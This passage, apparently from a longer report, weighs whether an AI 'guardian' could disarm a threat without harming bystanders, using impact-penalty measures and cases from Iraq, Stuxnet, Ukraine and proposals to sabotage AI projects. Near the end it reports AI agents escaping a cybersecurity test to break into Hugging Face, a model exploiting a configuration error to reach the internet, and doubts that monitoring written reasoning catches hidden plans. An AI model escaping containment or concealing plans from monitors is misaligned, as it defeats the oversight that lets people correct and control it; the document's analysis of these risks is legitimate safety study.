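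This empowerment measure would be much less reliable as the penalty itself. The quantity it estimates can't be negative, so the −0.094 for failed logins reflects estimation error, which is large compared with 0.268. On a discussion website, a model from the Qwen family scored well because 40% of its runs went to real sites outside the test. In a customer-service test where every model failed nearly all of its tasks, the smallest models seemed the most empowered because they invented tool calls that produced many different error messages. A guardian with this measure in its objective could apparently score well on preserving a bystander's empowerment by leaving them able to produce many different error messages.

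The estimates also depend on what agents have done. If a target has never used its plant to make a weapon, there is no record of what the weapon would do, so the method can't detect the capacity the guardian is supposed to remove. Threats also work mostly through indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment leaves out such influence.

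There is a simpler measure for bystanders, at least. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), also led by Krakovna, gives the example of an agent that must eliminate a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. Researchers could build the proposed test around that task, on a simulated office network. One account holds software ready to encrypt everyone's files, and the guardian has an administrator's tools. Before and after the guardian acts, a script tries a fixed list of jobs from every user's account, such as opening a shared folder or sending an invoice. The jobs that used to work and now fail determine the goal side effect score. Running the same list from the target's account would show whether the guardian removed only the malicious software or locked its owner out of the network.

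## Whether disarmament can be aimed at the right target alone: real cases

In a test on a simulated office network, researchers would know which account holds the malicious software and could list every job the other users need to do. Anyone who disarms a real state or company knows much less. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the guardian can quantify the threat, that it can confine the loss to the target, and that nobody relied on the capacity it removes. Iraq, Iran and Ukraine each lost weapons or equipment while at least one of these assumptions was doubtful. People, not AIs, made these decisions, so the cases test the assumptions but not any formula. A more recent proposal, to sabotage dangerous AI projects, would depend on all three assumptions.

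### Iraq from 1991 to 2004

After a US-led alliance drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its long-range missiles. Inspectors went in to check. The Council also kept the trade sanctions it had imposed in 1990 to press the government to comply.

The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, judged that the country had finished destroying its chemical weapons stockpile by the end of 1991. In 2004 it recovered a small number of old chemical munitions and thought that more might turn up. Charles Duelfer, who led the group by then, told the US Senate that Iraq had also destroyed its biological weapons and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*.

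But Iraq destroyed many of these weapons on its own, without inspectors present to count them. Before the invasion, US intelligence agencies judged that it had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held as much as 500 metric tons of them. In the running example's terms, the risk from the stockpile had fallen almost to zero, but the estimate of p in Washington stayed high, because disarmament lowers other people's estimate of the danger only if they can see that it happened. The general purpose criterion doesn't help much here. It lets inspectors compare a stockpile with its stated purpose, but if they can't find the stockpile, they can't tell whether it was destroyed or hidden.

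Some danger remained. The Acronym Institute summarised Duelfer's view that Saddam Hussein gave up his weapons as a tactical retreat, mainly to end the sanctions, and kept some production capacity that he thought he could pass off as civilian. RFE/RL reported that he planned to restart the weapons programmes once sanctions ended. So a perfectly informed guardian would have found no stockpile to remove, but a leader who wanted one later and some dual-use plants. Continued inspection suits that situation much better than an invasion.

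Duelfer told the Senate that he couldn't definitively rule out that material was moved out of Iraq before the war or that Iraq kept some stocks, although he believed it kept none. The possibilities he left open were much smaller than the claims made before the invasion.

Apart from the government, ordinary Iraqis lost the most. Sanctions restricted trade for the whole country, and researchers still disagree about how many children died as a result. UNICEF said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. According to LSE, more detailed figures published in 2000 put the average death rate for children under five at 56 per 1,000 in 1984–89 and 131 per 1,000 in 1994–99.

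The 500,000 figure depends on its baseline, much as an impact penalty does. It compares mortality in the 1990s with a projected decline, so it would be smaller if the baseline were mortality staying at its late-1980s level. The Nation's *A Hard Look at Iraq Sanctions* reports that Richard Garfield, an expert on the health effects of sanctions, compared more than two dozen studies and estimated 227,000 excess deaths among young children from 1990 to March 1998. It adds that the researchers behind UNICEF's survey worked with the Iraqi government.

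That cooperation mattered later. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) found that surveys carried out since 2003 show no unusually high child mortality between 1991 and 2003, and concluded that the government had manipulated the earlier data. They also found no substantial fall in child mortality after 2003. If sanctions had doubled child mortality, it should have fallen once they ended, unless the war cancelled out the improvement.

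The Geneva International Centre for Justice, an advocacy group, defends the original survey in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*. It points to the large sample (about 24,000 households in the centre and south, and 14,000 in the north), the full birth histories, and a panel of experts that found no problems with the procedures or the data. These suggest a careful survey, but they would not necessarily reveal government interference. The later surveys seriously weaken the 500,000 figure and probably Garfield's lower one too, since he also found that mortality had doubled.

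The sanctions may still have done harm. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, a cross-country study, found health effects about as large as those of armed conflict. Those effects were particularly strong for unilateral and US sanctions, though, whereas the UN imposed the sanctions on Iraq. Mortality also leaves out much of what an option count would include. For example, a shopkeeper who can no longer import stock has lost options, even if everyone in the family survives.

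An option count would also have trouble with the sanctions because they worked by making life harder for the country, so the loss to bystanders was part of the method. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*, UN inspections helped convince Saddam Hussein to disarm. But if his main aim was to end the sanctions, inspections alone might have achieved less. Nobody can say how much of the civilian loss was necessary without knowing what he would have done under inspections without sanctions.

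The 2003 invasion then removed Iraq's government over a stockpile it no longer had, but did not remove the underlying knowledge. The Iraq Survey Group found that insurgents afterwards began their own chemical weapons effort with supplies and expertise from the local community. The effort was crude because they had no chemical weapons scientists or industrial-scale supplies, but it came from people the inspectors had never watched.

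### Stuxnet and the computers it passed through

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has confirmed this. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, at much higher enrichment, a bomb, and Iran said its programme was peaceful. The attack therefore removed dual-use capacity from an owner whose intentions were in dispute.

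The damage at Natanz was real but limited. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Because centrifuges of this type often break, they treated Stuxnet as only a possible cause. Two months later they were more confident. Their updated analysis, quoted in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), put the loss at about 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges then deployed and called the effect significant. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, records Iran's admission that saboteurs had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

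Losing one centrifuge in nine to Stuxnet did not stop Iran from accumulating enriched uranium, but it may have been a bigger setback than it looks. Albright and colleagues, quoted in Iran Times, estimated that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. Iran had deployed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 more to ordinary breakage, which would have left materials for another 2,000 to 5,000. On those figures, replacing the roughly 1,000 that Stuxnet broke would have used up between a fifth and a half of the reserve.

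The worm spread much further than the damage did. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. That is 100 infected computers for every broken centrifuge. The worm's destructive part was designed to act only on equipment like that at Natanz, and there are no well-documented cases of it breaking machinery elsewhere. The oil company Chevron said in 2012 that the worm had reached its network without doing harm. Other companies may have kept quiet about infections, so the lack of documented damage is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it seems.

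Different impact penalties would give this spread very different scores. A penalty on any change to the world would count the 100,000 altered computers as an enormous side effect. The goal side effect score would count almost nothing outside Natanz, because people could still do the same jobs on the infected machines. That seems closer to the truth, but it leaves out the work of cleaning up. If each computer took two hours to check and repair, the owners would have spent about 100 working years in total, even though no goal became unreachable.

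Stuxnet is therefore the best evidence in these cases that an attacker can confine physical damage to a chosen target, but much weaker evidence that confined damage lasts. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes a fire in July 2020 that destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, followed by an explosion and blackout there the next year. A guardian that chooses the narrowest plan may have to carry it out repeatedly, and each time it risks hurting someone else or provoking a response.

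### Ukraine and the loss of a possible deterrent

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of its nuclear weapons were in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to disarm, and by 1996 it had sent all the warheads to Russia and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's nuclear disarmament* says that Russia compensated Ukraine for the uranium in the warheads, which could fuel reactors, and that the United States paid to remove the missiles, silos and bombers.

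In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and "refrain from the threat or use of force" (quoted in Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, 2022). Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Many people have since asked whether the nuclear weapons Ukraine gave up were the only thing that would have protected it.

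One argument is that Ukraine never had a usable deterrent. According to the Belfer Center, Moscow kept operational control throughout. The German Marshall Fund's *Ukraine Was Right to Give Up its Nuclear Weapons* explains that electronic locks on most of the weapons meant only Moscow could trigger them. *Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine* discusses historian of war Lawrence Freedman's point that Ukraine was in no shape to operate such weapons in the mid-1990s, because its economy was in ruins and it badly needed friends abroad.

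Those on the other side point to what Ukraine could have built from what it had. It had physical possession of the weapons and a missile industry, and it considered seeking operational control of part of the stockpile. *A timeline of how Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal for peace*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, notes that some Ukrainian and American experts argued at the time that the weapons were Ukraine's only reliable deterrent against Russia.

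The two sides are partly answering different questions. There is strong evidence that Ukraine couldn't use the weapons in 1994, but it doesn't show that Ukraine could never have learned to. The invasions also don't show that a Ukrainian arsenal would have prevented them. If Ukraine had tried to take control of the weapons, it might have faced sanctions or a much earlier Russian attack.

The goal side effect score would count Ukraine's loss in full if it could have reached a working deterrent, and not at all if it couldn't. Heitzig and Potham's measure allows values in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ukraine had a 50% chance of gaining control after three years, and the measure discounts each year of delay by 10%. Its capability for that goal would be 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36. The measure squares this, adding about 0.13 to the sum used to calculate Ukraine's power, compared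 with 1 for a deterrent that already works. That seems a reasonable way to treat a capacity that its owner doesn't quite have yet.

Disarmament can expose the disarmed party because a neighbour considering an attack no longer has to allow for an armed response, which makes attacking less risky. A promise of protection can replace the weapons only if someone will enforce it. Ukraine's position was particularly awkward because it gave its warheads to Russia, the country it was most worried about, and accepted a promise from Russia in return.

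In the running example, a 10% risk that neighbours would attack the disarmed target raised the break-even probability from 1.67% to 4%. A guardian deciding whether to disarm Ukraine in 1994 would have needed to include the risk from Russia in the same way, and to look a long way ahead. Discounted at 10% a year, the harm of the 2022 invasion would have carried about 6% of its full weight in 1994. Compensation doesn't solve this problem, because reactor fuel and money for dismantling missiles do not stop an invasion.

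Ukraine's disarmament did benefit other countries. The Soviet collapse threatened to create several new nuclear states at once, and each extra arsenal would have brought some risk of accident, theft or war. But much of what Ukraine gave up went to Russia, so part of the danger moved there instead of disappearing. A score that includes Ukraine's loss but omits Russia's gain would not show this.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

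Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain dangerous AI development by threatening to disrupt it. They argued that major powers would interfere before a rival could use AI to gain permanent dominance, by means ranging from covert disruption to physical damage, and that fewer states would start such projects if everyone expected this. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

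The capacity at issue is a rival's ability to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest an "intelligence recursion" as the main trigger for action, in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research with no human involvement. They say most projections give this process months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

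In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a state could tell when a rival's AI project had become dangerous enough to sabotage, because AI research advances in small steps, without an event as unmistakable as a missile launch. They add that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. They also warn that sabotaging an American project might risk nuclear war, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

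Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under MAIM a state disrupts a project when it perceives an imminent threat, rather than retaliating after an attack, so nobody needs to survive a first strike or prove who attacked whom. They think some ambiguity about the red lines is useful, and that early, milder sabotage can signal a willingness to go further. They compare the idea with US efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme.

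Iran is a mixed precedent. Stuxnet slowed the expansion of Iran's centrifuge programme but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium, and more sabotage followed. Hendrycks and Khoja would count some delay as success, since they hope to hold off the most dangerous development for some years while states agree on verification. The greater difficulty is that states act on the threats they perceive, and US intelligence agencies wrongly perceived one in Iraq before 2003. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead states to escalate early or by mistake, but they blame this risk on the race to build superintelligence and expect their proposed transparency measures to reduce it.

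*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that those measures require security at the main AI projects to be strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage the projects. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly states that there must be some level of progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt in time. That condition may stop holding if developers need less hardware in future or hide it better.

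Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a rival's bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, and sabotage is self-defence. That answer is persuasive if the rival is making such a bid. In practice a state would usually know only that its rival has the capacity to make one and might have bad intentions, a case that McMahan's account of liability left open.

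Two of Rehman's co-authors, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, suggest leaving the rival's project alone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the US AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends resilience together with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience takes no options from anyone, so none of the penalties would apply to it. But it leaves a dangerous project running, which is a poor answer if the rival's AI might escape the rival's control.

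Supporters and critics have written less about bystanders. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends placing AI infrastructure far from population centres, which would save lives in a physical attack but would not protect the services that depend on the infrastructure. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and hit or landed near a third in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking and payments. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) adds that government bodies relied on the affected services and that some of the damage came from water used to fight fires. Iran was fighting a war, not disarming an AI project, but a payments outage harms a bank in the same way in either case.

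### OpenAI's agents and its customers

OpenAI would be a difficult target to disarm without hurting bystanders. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, its AI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that many AI developers use. Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that an internal research model was mainly responsible and that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. OpenAI said the break-in did not affect its customers' data or its products.

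The customers were therefore not the source of the danger. At the end of July, BNN Bloomberg reported OpenAI's claim that it had more than 1 billion active users (*OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). For September and October, OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT alone was 1.2 billion weekly users (ITHome, *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026). A state that disabled OpenAI's computing capacity to stop a few research models could cut off all of these people.

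By a rough calculation, the shutdown breaks even under net option counting only if it is certain to save 200 million people from an attack. This assumes that each of the 1.2 billion users has eight goals and would lose one, while each victim of the attack would lose six of eight. Under the inequality-averse measure, with ξ at 1, the figure is about 57 million, because losing one goal out of eight still leaves a person fairly well off. Many users could switch to another company's chatbot, which would lower both figures, but businesses that have built OpenAI's models into their products might lose more than one goal, which would raise them.

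OpenAI had much narrower measures available and used several of them.

| Measure | What it stops | Who loses options | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back one training run | The model that the run would produce | OpenAI, and customers who wait longer for that model | The danger may lie in another model |
| Pausing training of all the newest models | Several possible sources of danger | The same people, on a larger scale | Existing models remain |
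| Isolating and monitoring the agents | Some unauthorised activity | OpenAI, which pays for the extra computing | Agents may find gaps |
| Disabling the data centres | Training and customer services together | Up to 1.2 billion weekly users | The company can rebuild or move |

In August, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for some of its latest models and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Smaller runs continued, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. The company also aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of identifying worrying activity, and estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* puts the pause at two weeks. It also reports doubts about one of the main safeguards,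 reading a model's written reasoning, because a model may not write down a plan to break the rules.

Despite these measures, a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents*. Training resumed on October 1, after the company tightened security and blocked internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in its internal systems and had not verified the repairs.

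The pauses were easier on bystanders. ChatGPT's reported weekly users rose from more than 1 billion at the end of August to 1.2 billion in September and October, so the interruptions to training evidently didn't cause customers to leave. It is less clear whether the pauses were sufficient, and nobody knows whether a longer or wider one would have prevented the September incident.

A goal-preserving planner would pause one run rather than disable a data centre, if the pause removed the danger. But only OpenAI, or an authority that OpenAI obeys, can pause a single run. A rival state would probably have to use a less precise method. A guardian with a legal mandate to inspect the company and suspend particular runs could therefore do far less damage than one that relied on sabotage.

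### The three assumptions

Iraq is the clearest example of how a guardian can misjudge a threat. US intelligence agencies were confident that Iraq had weapons that had in fact been gone for more than a decade. A guardian can also miss a real threat. OpenAI detected suspicious activity by its own agents on July 19, six days after they had finished breaking into Hugging Face, and a foreign government would presumably have known even less. A guardian should therefore check its estimate of p with inspections before it acts, and the target needs some way to prove that it has already disarmed.

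An operation can sometimes confine the loss to its target. Stuxnet spread through about 100,000 computers but apparently broke machinery only at the Natanz plant, because the equipment there was distinctive. Sanctions on Iraq could not be that selective, and a data centre that trains a dangerous model may also process payments. How far a loss spreads depends on the method and on what the target shares with other people, so a guardian has to work this out separately for each operation.

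The assumption that nobody relied on the removed capacity looks the weakest. OpenAI's customers would notice a shutdown immediately, so a guardian could at least count them beforehand. Ukraine's possible loss of protection became apparent only after about two decades, and historians still disagree about whether the protection ever existed. Before removing weapons, a guardian should ask who might then attack the owner and who would defend it.

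These four cases can show that each assumption sometimes fails, but not how often it fails or how often disarmament succeeds. Iraq, Stuxnet and Ukraine are famous partly because they went wrong or caused lasting arguments, and disarmament that worked quietly would attract less attention. The fourth case, sabotaging a rival's AI project, is still mainly a proposal.
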